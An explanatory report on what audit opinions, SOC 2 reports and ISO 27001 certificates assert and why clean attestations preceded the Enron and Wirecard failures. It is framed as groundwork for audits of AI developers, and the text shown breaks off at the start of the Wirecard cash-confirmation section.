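# Clean audit opinions and security certifications that preceded major failures, and what they imply for audits of AI developers

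## What audit opinions and security certificates assert

An audit opinion on a company's accounts, a SOC 2 report on its data controls and an ISO 27001 certificate for its security management are all attestations. In an attestation, an independent examiner gives a written conclusion on a claim that an organisation (the auditee) makes about itself. The auditee usually chooses and pays the examiner. Enron and Wirecard held clean audit opinions shortly before they collapsed, and intruders have stolen data from many companies that held current security reports or certificates. This report examines what the examiners looked at in such cases, what they missed and why, and whether outside auditors of AI developers' safety practices would miss the same kinds of thing.

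Some problems that examiners appear to have missed were outside what they asserted, so the wording of the documents matters. A financial auditor gives an opinion on a result, the accounts. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on controls, the procedures and technical measures that should prevent or detect particular errors or attacks. An ISO 27001 certifier finds that an organisation's system for managing information security meets a published standard. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are process attestation in the strict sense. The examiner concludes that stated procedures exist and, in most cases, that people followed them, but not that the outcome was safe. A company can therefore suffer a breach even if its clean SOC 2 report was accurate. If accounts with a clean opinion turn out to be badly false, however, the opinion was wrong, whether or not the auditor was careless.

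### The opinion on the accounts

When managers prepare a company's accounts, they claim that the cash in the balance sheet exists, that the sales took place and that no debts are missing. The auditor gives an opinion on those claims. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies and sets the rules for their audits. Under *AS 1000* (2024), its standard on auditors' general responsibilities, an auditor should give a clean (or "unqualified") opinion only after following the board's standards and collecting enough suitable evidence to conclude that the accounts as a whole are fair "in all material respects". An auditor who finds a serious misstatement has to qualify the opinion or, in the worst case, reject the accounts. One who cannot get enough evidence to form an opinion has to decline to give one, or resign.

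An error is "material" if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor, and auditors express this threshold as a sum of money. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate $50,000 of misstatement in a $1 million account. If the errors in a sample point to about $10,000 of misstatement across the whole account, the auditor may reasonably accept it. An auditor can therefore give a clean opinion on accounts that they know contain errors.

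A standard audit offers at most reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The PCAOB does not put a percentage on it.

Many US-listed companies also receive a second opinion, in which the auditor states whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the date of management's assessment. This opinion is much more like a SOC 2 report than like the opinion on the accounts.

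### What auditors promise about fraud

In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2401* requires auditors to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, "whether due to fraud or error", although auditors sometimes tell the public that finding fraud is not their job. The requirement covers only fraud that distorts the accounts, as the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* page points out, so bribery or theft that leaves the figures materially correct falls outside it.

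The PCAOB also explains why an audit can miss fraud. Managers can override controls that otherwise seem to work. They can forge documents, and the PCAOB accepts that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. Employees can agree on a false story, and an outside party in league with management can send the auditor a false confirmation. Confirmations that the auditor obtains directly from a bank or a customer are normally among the best evidence available. The board concludes that "even a properly planned and performed audit" may fail to detect a material fraud. The PCAOB's archived *AU Section 316A*, an earlier fraud standard, contains the disclaimer about authenticating documents in almost the same words.

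The same standard still requires auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and to refuse evidence that is less than persuasive. Where auditors see a risk of fraud, it suggests unannounced counts of stock or cash, or telephoning major customers as well as writing to them. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, an October 2022 statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator, reported recent shortcomings in how auditors met these responsibilities and warned against a bias toward planning for honest error and overlooking fraud.

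The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards apply in much of the world outside the United States, has since tightened its fraud standard, ISA 240. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026), an accounting firm's guide for companies, describes stronger duties for auditors on risk assessment, scepticism and reporting. These duties had not yet taken effect in July 2026. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the rules for audits of unlisted US companies, proposed a replacement for its fraud standard in *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025).

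### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work around the chance of being wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. It has three components:

- Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement or to catch it in time.
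- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will then miss it.

The board calls audit risk a "function" of these components. The Tennessee Society of CPAs' *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* describes inherent and control risk as factors in a product, and the usual textbook form multiplies all three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

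Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. She sets inherent risk at 100% to be cautious, and judges that the company's controls would stop about half of material misstatements, so control risk is 50%. Then 0.05 = 1.00 × 0.50 × detection risk, so detection risk is 10%. This means her own tests can miss a material misstatement no more than one time in ten. If she did not rely on the controls, her tests could miss only one in twenty, and she would have to examine more items.

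To rely on a company's controls, an auditor has to test both their design and their operation. If the company requires two managers to approve every large payment, she tests the design by considering whether the rule would stop a false payment if everyone obeyed it. She tests the operation by checking whether people did obey it, for instance by taking payments from across the year and looking for both approvals. Tests of the figures themselves, such as writing to a customer about an unpaid invoice, are separate and are called substantive procedures.

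An auditor who rates a company's controls as reliable can do much less testing. An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons of the figures miss a misstatement and the risk that detailed tests miss it. If control risk, the risk that the company's own controls miss a misstatement, is 10% and the comparisons don't help, the detailed tests can miss a misstatement half the time and the audit still meets its 5% risk target. At the same control risk, if the comparisons miss only 30% of misstatements, the auditor may not need the detailed tests at all.

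Suppose the auditor rated control risk at 10% and settled for detailed tests that miss half of all misstatements, but managers were overriding the controls. True control risk is then 100%, and the chance of missing the misstatement is 50%, ten times the 5% target. The model also treats its risks as independent, although a dishonest manager can both defeat the control and forge the auditor's evidence. The PCAOB warns that the formula leaves out factors, and its appendix assumes the auditor makes no mistakes such as choosing the wrong test or failing to recognise an error in plain view. The 5% is an illustrative planning target and was not derived from counts of failed audits.

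### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report covers a service organisation, such as a cloud host or software supplier, whose customers want some assurance about their data without each sending in an auditor. It is not a certificate. The arc42 page *SOC 2*, a reference for software engineers, explains that a licensed accountant examines the controls and writes a report, which the company shares with customers and prospects.

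The accountant assesses the controls against criteria in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Of the five categories in the title, only security is compulsory, according to Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, and the criteria do not prescribe particular controls. Processing integrity means that a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation. The AICPA adds "points of focus" under each criterion as guidance, but an examiner need not check that the company has addressed each one.

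The company also largely sets the standard it is judged against. Many of the criteria require controls to be good enough "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination the AICPA ties those objectives to the system's requirements and to management's commitments to customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements. The availability category, for instance, sets no minimum level of performance. Two companies can therefore both hold clean reports even if one has promised and built far more protection than the other.

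A Type II report contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management, and the auditor's opinion, along with the auditor's tests and their results (Blanco-Best, 2022, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*). The auditor examines management's assertion. At ANS, a British IT services company, the general manager for security signed a statement that the company's controls had operated effectively from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025, so as to give reasonable assurance that ANS met its commitments (ANS, 2025). The statement did not claim that nobody had broken into the company's systems.

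A Type I report covers a company's description of its system and the design of its controls at a single date. For the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the auditor gathered evidence on whether the description met the criteria and whether the controls were suitably designed. A Type II report also covers how the controls operated over a period. A company can obtain a Type I report for a control that its staff have barely begun to use, so it is worth checking which type a report is.

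When a test finds a failure, such as a departed employee's account that stayed open, the auditor records an exception. An exception does not by itself lead the auditor to qualify the opinion. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, tells candidates to weigh the exception's nature, cause, frequency and severity, and its effect on the relevant criterion. If the failures mean that the company missed a criterion, the auditor qualifies the opinion, which then means that the controls were effective except in that respect. A reader who looks only at a clean opinion can therefore miss a page of failed tests. Deloitte (2025) advises customers to check both the opinion and the test results, and to ask whether the auditor tested the company's fixes.

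Two further conditions, about suppliers and customers, narrow the opinion. Most service companies rely on suppliers, and management may either leave a supplier's controls out of the examination (the carve-out method) or have the auditor examine the relevant ones (the inclusive method). The travel company ATPI (2025) carved out Microsoft Azure, which hosts its systems, and TripStax, which supplies software. Its report lists the types of control that ATPI assumes these suppliers have but does not disclose the controls they actually have. A service company may also assume that its customers will take certain measures, called complementary user entity controls, such as removing departing employees' accounts or protecting passwords. The ANS assertion holds only if the suppliers' and customers' controls worked as well.

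Carve-outs are sensible because a small software firm can hardly send auditors into Microsoft's data centres, and a large supplier will often have its own SOC 2 report. But someone has to obtain that report, check whether its dates and scope fit, and then look at the suppliers that it carves out in turn. The AICPA also offers a broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity. Blanco-Best explains that in this examination management is responsible for every control in its security programme, including those that a third party performs.

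Even within its scope, the opinion comes with caveats. In a public summary report on the accounting firm PwC's own controls (2023), the auditor listed limits that apply to any system of controls: human error, fraud, targeted social engineering, advanced persistent threats (patient, well-resourced intruders), weaknesses at third parties and the circumvention of controls. Few breaches would fall outside that list. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) notes that for periods ending after 15 December 2018, the company's description has to disclose system incidents. However, the full report goes only to readers who know the system well enough to understand it. The general public can at most see a SOC 3 report, which gives the opinion without the tests.

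### What a sample can prove

A control may operate thousands of times a year, and the auditor looks at a few dozen instances, often 25. If a share *p* of all instances were faulty, the chance that 25 drawn at random would all be in order would be (1 − *p*)²⁵, which equals 5% when *p* is 11.3%. So an auditor who finds no faults in 25 instances can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%.

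McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an AICPA guide, gives the same kind of bound for other samples. Each entry below is the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

| Items tested | No failures found | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
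| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The PCAOB uses the second row in its own example, in which an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate may be satisfied with 60 items and no failures, while two failures would probably be too many. A clean sample of 25 is much weaker evidence, because if a control fails 5% of the time, a random sample of that size will contain no failures in 28% of audits.

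This may be good enough for financial accounts, since a payment that lacks an approval is often still proper, and small errors have to add up before they matter. In security, one user account left open may be enough for an intruder. Suppose 1,000 people left a company during the year, and the auditor checks 25 of them and finds every user account closed. That result is compatible with roughly 110 accounts still being open. If exactly one stayed open, the sample had a 2.5% chance of including it.

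These figures also assume that the auditor draws at random from a complete list. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and gives the example of unpaid invoices that were never recorded. Similarly, a security auditor who samples from an inventory cannot find a forgotten server that is missing from it, however large the sample.

### ISO 27001 certificates

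ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to decide how to protect its information and to check that it is doing so. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) but does not certify organisations against it. Commercial certification bodies do, and the organisations they certify pay them.

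The organisation first writes a scope statement, which may cover the whole company or only one product, office or data centre, and the certificate includes that statement. A breach outside the scope has no bearing on the certificate, but customers who see only a logo on a website are unlikely to know what the scope is.

Next the organisation assesses its risks and writes a statement of applicability. This document lists the controls the organisation considers necessary, records whether each is in place, and gives reasons for leaving out any of the 93 reference controls in the annex to the standard's 2022 edition. Management may also accept a risk and do nothing further about it. The certifier examines whether the organisation made these decisions by a proper method and acts on them. Outsiders usually see neither the statement of applicability nor the audit findings, so an ISO certificate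 gives them far less to read than a SOC 2 report does.

In the first audit for an ISO certificate, auditors review documents and readiness, then return to check whether people work as the documents describe. A major nonconformity, a failure that casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its purpose, blocks the certificate until the organisation corrects it. For a minor one, a credible plan to correct it is enough. The certificate is valid for three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a year, and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Unlike a Type II SOC 2 report, which covers a period that has already ended, an ISO certificate remains valid for a period that auditors have not yet examined.

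National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial, partly by watching their auditors at work. In many countries, though, unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so customers have to look for the accreditation mark to tell whether a certifier is accredited.

### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is accountants' term for the difference between what readers think an audit provides and what auditors undertake to provide. When the PCAOB drafted the standard that became AS 1000, the Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents US audit firms, objected that the draft would expand auditors' responsibilities and confuse investors about the level of assurance. The accounting firm Grant Thornton feared that the draft could widen the expectation gap.

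Audit firms are right that the gap exists, though they have an interest in saying so because wider duties bring wider liability. The final text of AS 1000 does little to close it. The PCAOB opens the standard with the auditor's "fundamental obligation to protect investors", and thirteen paragraphs later repeats that reasonable assurance is not absolute. An investor who reads the first passage and a defence lawyer who reads the second will disagree about what the auditor owed.

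The phrase can also obscure why a clean opinion preceded a company's failure. Investors may have counted on something that no auditor promised, the standard may have required too little, or the auditor may have fallen short of the standard. In the last case, investors' expectations are irrelevant. An auditor deceived by a bank officer who was colluding with management may have done everything the rules require, but an auditor who never contacted the bank will find that much harder to claim.

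## Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had given clean opinions on its accounts for every year from 1997 to 2000. Less than a month before the filing, Enron announced that all four sets of accounts were wrong.

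Three inquiries examined Andersen's role. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, traced the main transactions for a special committee of Enron's board. They could not compel anyone to testify, and Andersen showed them only some of its working papers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) draws on over a million subpoenaed pages. Batson (2003), in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, considered who might owe the bankrupt company damages.

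Powers and colleagues give the size of the corrections, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Net income first reported | Overstatement of net income | Debt left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

### Special purpose entities and the 3% test

Enron was investing heavily in businesses that would earn little for years. More borrowing would have threatened its credit rating, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. So it moved assets into special purpose entities. These are companies, partnerships or trusts that a sponsor sets up for a narrow purpose, and they can borrow in their own name.

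A sponsor normally has to consolidate such an entity, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own accounts. Under the rules of the late 1990s, Enron could avoid this if an independent owner controlled the entity, had invested at least 3% of the entity's capital, and kept that money at risk throughout. The SEC's staff had set the 3% as a minimum, and a risky entity might need more.

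An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore borrow $97 million without the debt appearing on Enron's balance sheet, as long as an outsider put in the other $3 million. If the outsider's stake turned out to be $2 million, Enron had to put the whole $97 million on its balance sheet.

### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron agreed to buy CalPERS out for $383 million and needed a new partner. The new partner was Chewco, and its manager was Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow.

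Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor. Chewco borrowed $240 million from Barclays Bank under an Enron guarantee and took a $132 million advance from JEDI. The remaining $11.5 million, almost exactly 3% of the total, had to be independent equity. Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two shell companies. The documents let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it equity, which Powers and colleagues note was not unusual at the time.

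Barclays then demanded security, and on 30 December 1997 JEDI wired $6.6 million into reserve accounts pledged to the bank. Because Barclays could recover that money, it was not at risk, and at most $4.9 million, or 1.3% of Chewco's capital, could count towards the test. Chewco therefore failed the test, and JEDI's debts should have been on Enron's balance sheet from the start.

Andersen reviewed the Chewco deal in 1997 and billed $80,000. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the firm knew a large financial institution had supplied the $11.4 million but did not know about the cash collateral. When Enron's staff produced the documents in the autumn of 2001, Andersen agreed that Chewco failed the test and notified Enron of "possible illegal acts".

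Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove Berardino's account. Many of those who worked on the deal for Enron claimed not to remember the collateral, while others said people had discussed it openly. Andersen's working papers show that it knew of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco and had traced the cash in JEDI's records. The $6.6 million came out of that payment, so tracing the cash one step further would have led Andersen to the reserve accounts. If it had asked Barclays to confirm the terms of its funding and any security it held, it would probably have learned of the pledge.

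### The LJM partnerships

Enron's board allowed Fastow to manage and invest in the next two partnerships himself. These were LJM1, from June 1999, and LJM2, from October 1999. Both would do business with Enron while he was its chief financial officer. He made more than $30 million from them.

The partnerships did over 20 deals with Enron. In the last two quarters of 1999, they bought seven assets that Enron wanted off its books, and Enron later bought back five of them. LJM made a profit every time, even on assets that had apparently lost value. A sale on those terms looks a lot like a loan. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised to protect LJM against loss in three of the deals, but they thought innocent explanations were also plausible.

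The first LJM deal concerned Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company whose shares Enron had bought for $10 million. By May 1999 the shares were worth about $300 million, but Enron could not sell them before the end of the year and wanted protection against a fall in their price. Swap Sub, an entity owned by LJM1 and controlled by Fastow, gave Enron the right to sell it the shares at $56 each in 2004.

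That promise was a liability of about $104 million. Swap Sub held $3.75 million in cash and 1.6 million Enron shares against it. The shares had a market value of about $130 million, but they were worth only about $80 million to Swap Sub because it could not sell them for four years. Swap Sub's liabilities therefore exceeded its assets by about $20 million from the start, so it had no equity. If the shares had been valued at the full market price, Swap Sub would have seemed to have equity of about $30 million.

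Powers and colleagues found that Andersen had done at least some of its calculations at the full price, which may explain why it approved the deal. Berardino conceded that the team's judgment in 1999 had been wrong. He attributed the error to complex questions of valuation rather than missing information.

### The Raptors

In 2000 Enron applied the same idea to a large group of its investments through four entities known as the Raptors. In a normal hedge, an outsider is paid to bear any loss and has its own money to cover it. The Raptors promised to pay Enron if the investments lost value, but three of the four held mainly Enron's own shares or contracts to receive them.

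Suppose a company gives such an entity two million of its own shares, worth $50 each, and an outsider adds $3 million in cash. The entity promises to cover any loss on the company's investments, which then fall in value by $60 million.

| Company's share price | Entity's assets | Owed to the company | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $103m | $60m | none |
| $30 | $63m | $60m | none |
| $20 | $43m | $60m | $17m |

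At a share price of $50 or $30, the company reports no loss, but nearly all of its compensation comes from shares it handed over itself, because the outsider can lose no more than $3 million. At $20, the hedge fails even in the accounts. The share price is also most likely to fall when the investments are doing badly, which is when the company needs the hedge.

LJM2 had less at stake than the outsider in this example. It put $30 million into each Raptor to satisfy the 3% test, but under an unwritten understanding, no hedging would begin until LJM2 had received a return, usually of $41 million or more. In the first Raptor, Enron funded this return by paying the entity $41 million for an option that would pay off only if Enron's share price fell well below its current level. By the time hedging started, LJM2 had recovered its investment with a profit. Enron still counted the $30 million as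 equity at risk, while Fastow told LJM2's investors that their return did not depend on the hedges.

Andersen required Enron to recalculate the 3% test each time a Raptor entered into a new hedge. Enron dated all of the first Raptor's hedges 3 August 2000 so that it needed only one calculation, although the parties did not finalize many of them until mid-September. Shares of Avici Systems, one of the hedged investments, were at their all-time high on 3 August. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses on Avici.

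By December 2000, two of the four Raptors owed Enron more than they could pay. Enron's accountants, working with Andersen, had the four guarantee one another for 45 days, which let Enron avoid recording a loss on them at year-end. In March 2001 Enron put more of its own stock into the Raptors and recorded a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million. It closed them that September. Powers and colleagues calculate that the Raptors had contributed more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings for the second half of 2000, a period that Andersen audited.

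Andersen helped design the Raptors, charged about $1.3 million for its work on them, and then audited the accounts that included them. This is self-review, in which an auditor judges work that its own firm helped design. When Enron staff presented the first Raptor to the board's finance committee in May 2000, they listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk. To address it, they said that Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen had reviewed the transaction, so the directors were relying on Andersen's review of its own work.

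### The $1.2 billion correction

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge from closing the Raptors and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity (assets minus debts). Most of the reduction corrected a basic bookkeeping error.

The Raptors had paid for Enron's shares with promissory notes, which are written promises to pay later. Enron recorded the notes as assets and raised its equity by the same amount. It should have subtracted the notes from equity, leaving the total unchanged, because issuing shares increases equity only when the company receives payment, and Enron had not yet received any money.

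Enron made this mistake with $172 million of notes in April 2000 and again with $828 million in March 2001. The remaining $200 million or so arose when it closed the Raptors. Only the $172 million was in accounts that Andersen had audited, those for the end of 2000. It was about 1.5% of the roughly $11.5 billion of equity that Enron reported. The $828 million appeared in quarterly reports for 2001, which auditors review but do not audit.

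It is therefore wrong to say that a clean audit opinion missed the $1.2 billion. Andersen may still share the blame for the larger error, since Enron's accountants said that it had approved the entries in March 2001, though Andersen apparently disputed this.

### The opinion on Enron's controls

Enron's annual report for 2000 carried a second statement by Andersen, which concluded that the company's accounting controls were good enough to give reasonable assurance of reliable accounts (Stevenson and Gerth, 2002, *Safeguards Didn't Stop Enron's Fall to Earth*). In a letter to Andersen, Enron described the engagement as an examination of management's assertions about its controls. This was process attestation, and the inquiries show how some of those controls had worked in practice.

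The board had accepted Fastow's conflict of interest on condition that Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve every LJM deal. The closing documents for the first Raptor were dated 18 April 2000, but the two officers signed the approval sheet between 22 May and 12 June, and Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, never signed it. Powers and colleagues found no approval sheet for the third Raptor. Skilling and the two officers did not sign the sheet for the fourth, a deal from September 2000, until March 2001, after Andersen had given its opinions.

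An auditor who asked for the paperwork on these few deals would have seen most of this in an afternoon. The control was also poorly designed, because neither officer had a procedure for identifying all the LJM deals he was supposed to approve. It is unclear how far Andersen tested any of this. Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen had failed in its responsibilities on the controls as well as the accounts.

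### What Andersen's partners knew

On 5 February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an e-mail one of them wrote the next day, they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest, the importance of the LJM deals to Enron's income, and the disclosures in the footnotes. They also considered whether the size of the fees might seem to threaten the firm's independence, and thought fees could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep the client.

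A week after that e-mail, Andersen's lead partner on the account, David Duncan, told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the required disclosures "for adequacy" and would give a clean opinion. According to Powers and colleagues, Andersen never told the committee about its partners' reservations.

Andersen's audit teams consulted a group of technical experts on difficult accounting. In a memo dated 28 December 2000, the Houston team recorded that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about the Raptors' guarantees. An amended version, dated 12 October 2001, adds that the two partners had advised that the guarantees were not a permissible way to avoid the loss. If the amendment is accurate, the Houston team overruled the experts and left their objection out of the file for more than nine months. Documents that congressional investigators released in 2002 also show that Carl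 Bass, a partner in the technical group, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and that Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained.

For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen pointed out that the $27 million included tax advice and work connected with the audit. The total was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office and to Duncan's career. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations faulted Enron's board for letting its outside auditor also do internal audit and consulting work.

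The fees gave Andersen a motive to approve Enron's accounts, but we cannot tell from this case how much they affected its judgment. The firm might have approved the same accounts for half the money, and the audit fee alone was worth keeping. Experiments that vary who pays the auditor are a better way to test the effect of fees.

### Andersen's defence and the criminal case

Andersen rejected the Powers findings as soon as they appeared. It blamed Enron's collapse on poor business decisions and said the decision to fund the partnerships with Enron stock lay "solely with Enron officials" (Andersen, 2002). In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman called the findings self-serving because Enron's board had picked the investigators, and repeated that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco.

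The complaint about the investigators has some merit. One of them, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee when it considered the Raptors, although he took no part in the sections that judged the board. The investigators also got their accounting advice from Deloitte, a competitor of Andersen. But Batson, who reported to a court, was at least as critical. He found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Andersen had been negligent and had aided Enron's officers in breaching their duties. Aiding a breach requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Batson did not rule on liability, and he noted that Andersen could argue that the officers' misconduct counted as Enron's own, which might reduce or defeat a claim by the company.

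The government prosecuted Andersen for destroying documents but never tried it for the audits. In October 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron, an in-house lawyer reminded the audit team of the firm's document policy, and staff shredded large quantities of Enron papers. The policy predated the crisis. *Enron*, a set of law-school readings by Baird and Picker (2002), lists a version from February 2000. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. Mary Ann Morrison's 2004 article *Rush to Judgment* argued that the government and the press had condemned the whole firm too hastily.

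In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction. The trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong, or that the shredding was linked to a particular official proceeding. The Court sent the case back without finding Andersen innocent, and prosecutors chose not to retry it. The ruling lends weight to Morrison's complaint about how the firm ended, but the Court did not consider the quality of the Enron audits.

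### Deception, error and acceptance

If Berardino's account is true, Chewco is the strongest case of deception by the client. There is also some evidence that when Enron bought out Chewco in 2001, Enron's staff vaguely described one payment as "breakage costs" to avoid Andersen's attention. Any secret promises to protect LJM against loss would also count as deception by the client.

The Rhythms valuation was Andersen's own error, and its failure to object to the promissory notes probably was too. A careful second reader at the firm could have caught either error.

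The Raptors had the largest effect on any single year's earnings, and Andersen knew about them and accepted them. Powers and colleagues had "no question" that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features. Andersen also accepted misstatements that Enron left uncorrected. In 1997 it proposed corrections worth $51 million, and Enron declined to make them. Enron reported only $105 million of net income that year, but Andersen called the corrections immaterial after comparing them with the profit of a more normal year. In a letter covering the third quarter of 2000, Enron again acknowledged misstatements that Andersen had raised and the company had left uncorrected as immaterial. Duncan wrote in notes for a 1999 audit committee meeting that many of Enron's practices pushed limits and that others might see them differently.

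An argument from Andersen that each practice was defensible under the rules would have been incomplete. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites a 1969 appeals court decision in which the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. Andersen already had the facts about the Raptors, so it needed someone with enough independence and authority to refuse the accounting, rather than larger samples or more letters to banks.

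### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In mid-July 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) was still comparing a House bill and a Senate bill on auditing. President Bush signed the resulting law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on 30 July. Much of it concerns the auditor's independence:

- An auditor may not keep a listed client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. Tax advice and some other services remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.
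- The audit committee, which consists of independent directors, hires, pays and oversees the auditor in place of management.
- The lead audit partner must rotate off a client after five years, and an audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit in the previous year.

The Act also created the PCAOB and gave it power to inspect and discipline auditors. Until then, accounting firms had largely reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001, with extra attention to the Houston office, and gave the firm a clean report. Powers and colleagues mention in a footnote that the review did not cover Andersen's work for Enron.

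The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts. It also criminalized destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. The Act did not change the 3% test for keeping entities off a company's balance sheet. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, replaced that test in 2003.

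Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers must assess their company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on them. Enron had obtained a clean opinion of this kind before any law required one. The PCAOB has since set much more detailed rules for the testing behind such opinions. The company being audited still pays for the audit, and the Act's ban on consulting by auditors would not have applied to the $25 million that Enron paid Andersen for its audit.

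## Wirecard and EY

Andersen knew how Enron's Raptors worked and accepted the accounting. EY, which audited the German payments company Wirecard, says that fraudsters deceived it about whether the company's cash existed, a much simpler question. The key audit evidence in this case is therefore external confirmation, such as a bank's direct reply to the auditor.

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites and belonged to the DAX 30, an index of Germany's largest listed companies. EY gave it clean opinions for almost a decade. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from trustee accounts in Asia. This was about a quarter of its reported assets, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Some later accounts give a smaller sum. dpa's *Wirecard*, a news agency report from December 2026 on the criminal trial, gives €1.7 billion without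 explaining the difference. Wirecard collapsed a week after the admission. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* puts the losses of its roughly 50,000 shareholders at €24 billion.

### The third-party business

About half of Wirecard's reported revenue, and all of its profit, came from payments that other companies supposedly processed on its behalf. Wirecard called this third-party acquiring. The main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and Payeasy in the Philippines, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026).

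KPMG's *Über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), the report of a special investigation for Wirecard's supervisory board, describes how the arrangement worked on paper. Wirecard referred merchants to a partner, which handled their card payments and charged them fees. Wirecard recorded the whole fee as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, and the partner owed Wirecard the difference.

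Suppose merchants paid €10 million in fees in one quarter and the partner's commission was €4 million. Wirecard would record €10 million of revenue, €4 million of costs and €6 million owed by the partner. The partner would usually settle this debt by paying a trustee in Singapore instead of Wirecard. The stated reason was that the trustee held the money as security for Wirecard's promise to cover the partners' losses, for instance when shoppers reversed their payments or a card network imposed a fine. Wirecard still counted the money as its own cash.

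An outsider could see that the business was strangely profitable. In 2019 the Financial Times (FT) published figures, which KPMG quotes, from an internal Wirecard spreadsheet. In the spreadsheet, the three partners accounted for €290 million of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2016, or 95% of the group's total. The Dubai partner alone had supposedly earned €173 million on €4.2 billion of payments, a margin of about 4.1%. The same figures imply a margin of about 0.2% on the other €58 billion or so that Wirecard processed that year. Wirecard's allocation of costs partly determined how profit was split within the group, but it could hardly explain an eighteenfold difference in margins.

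### Who vouched for the cash

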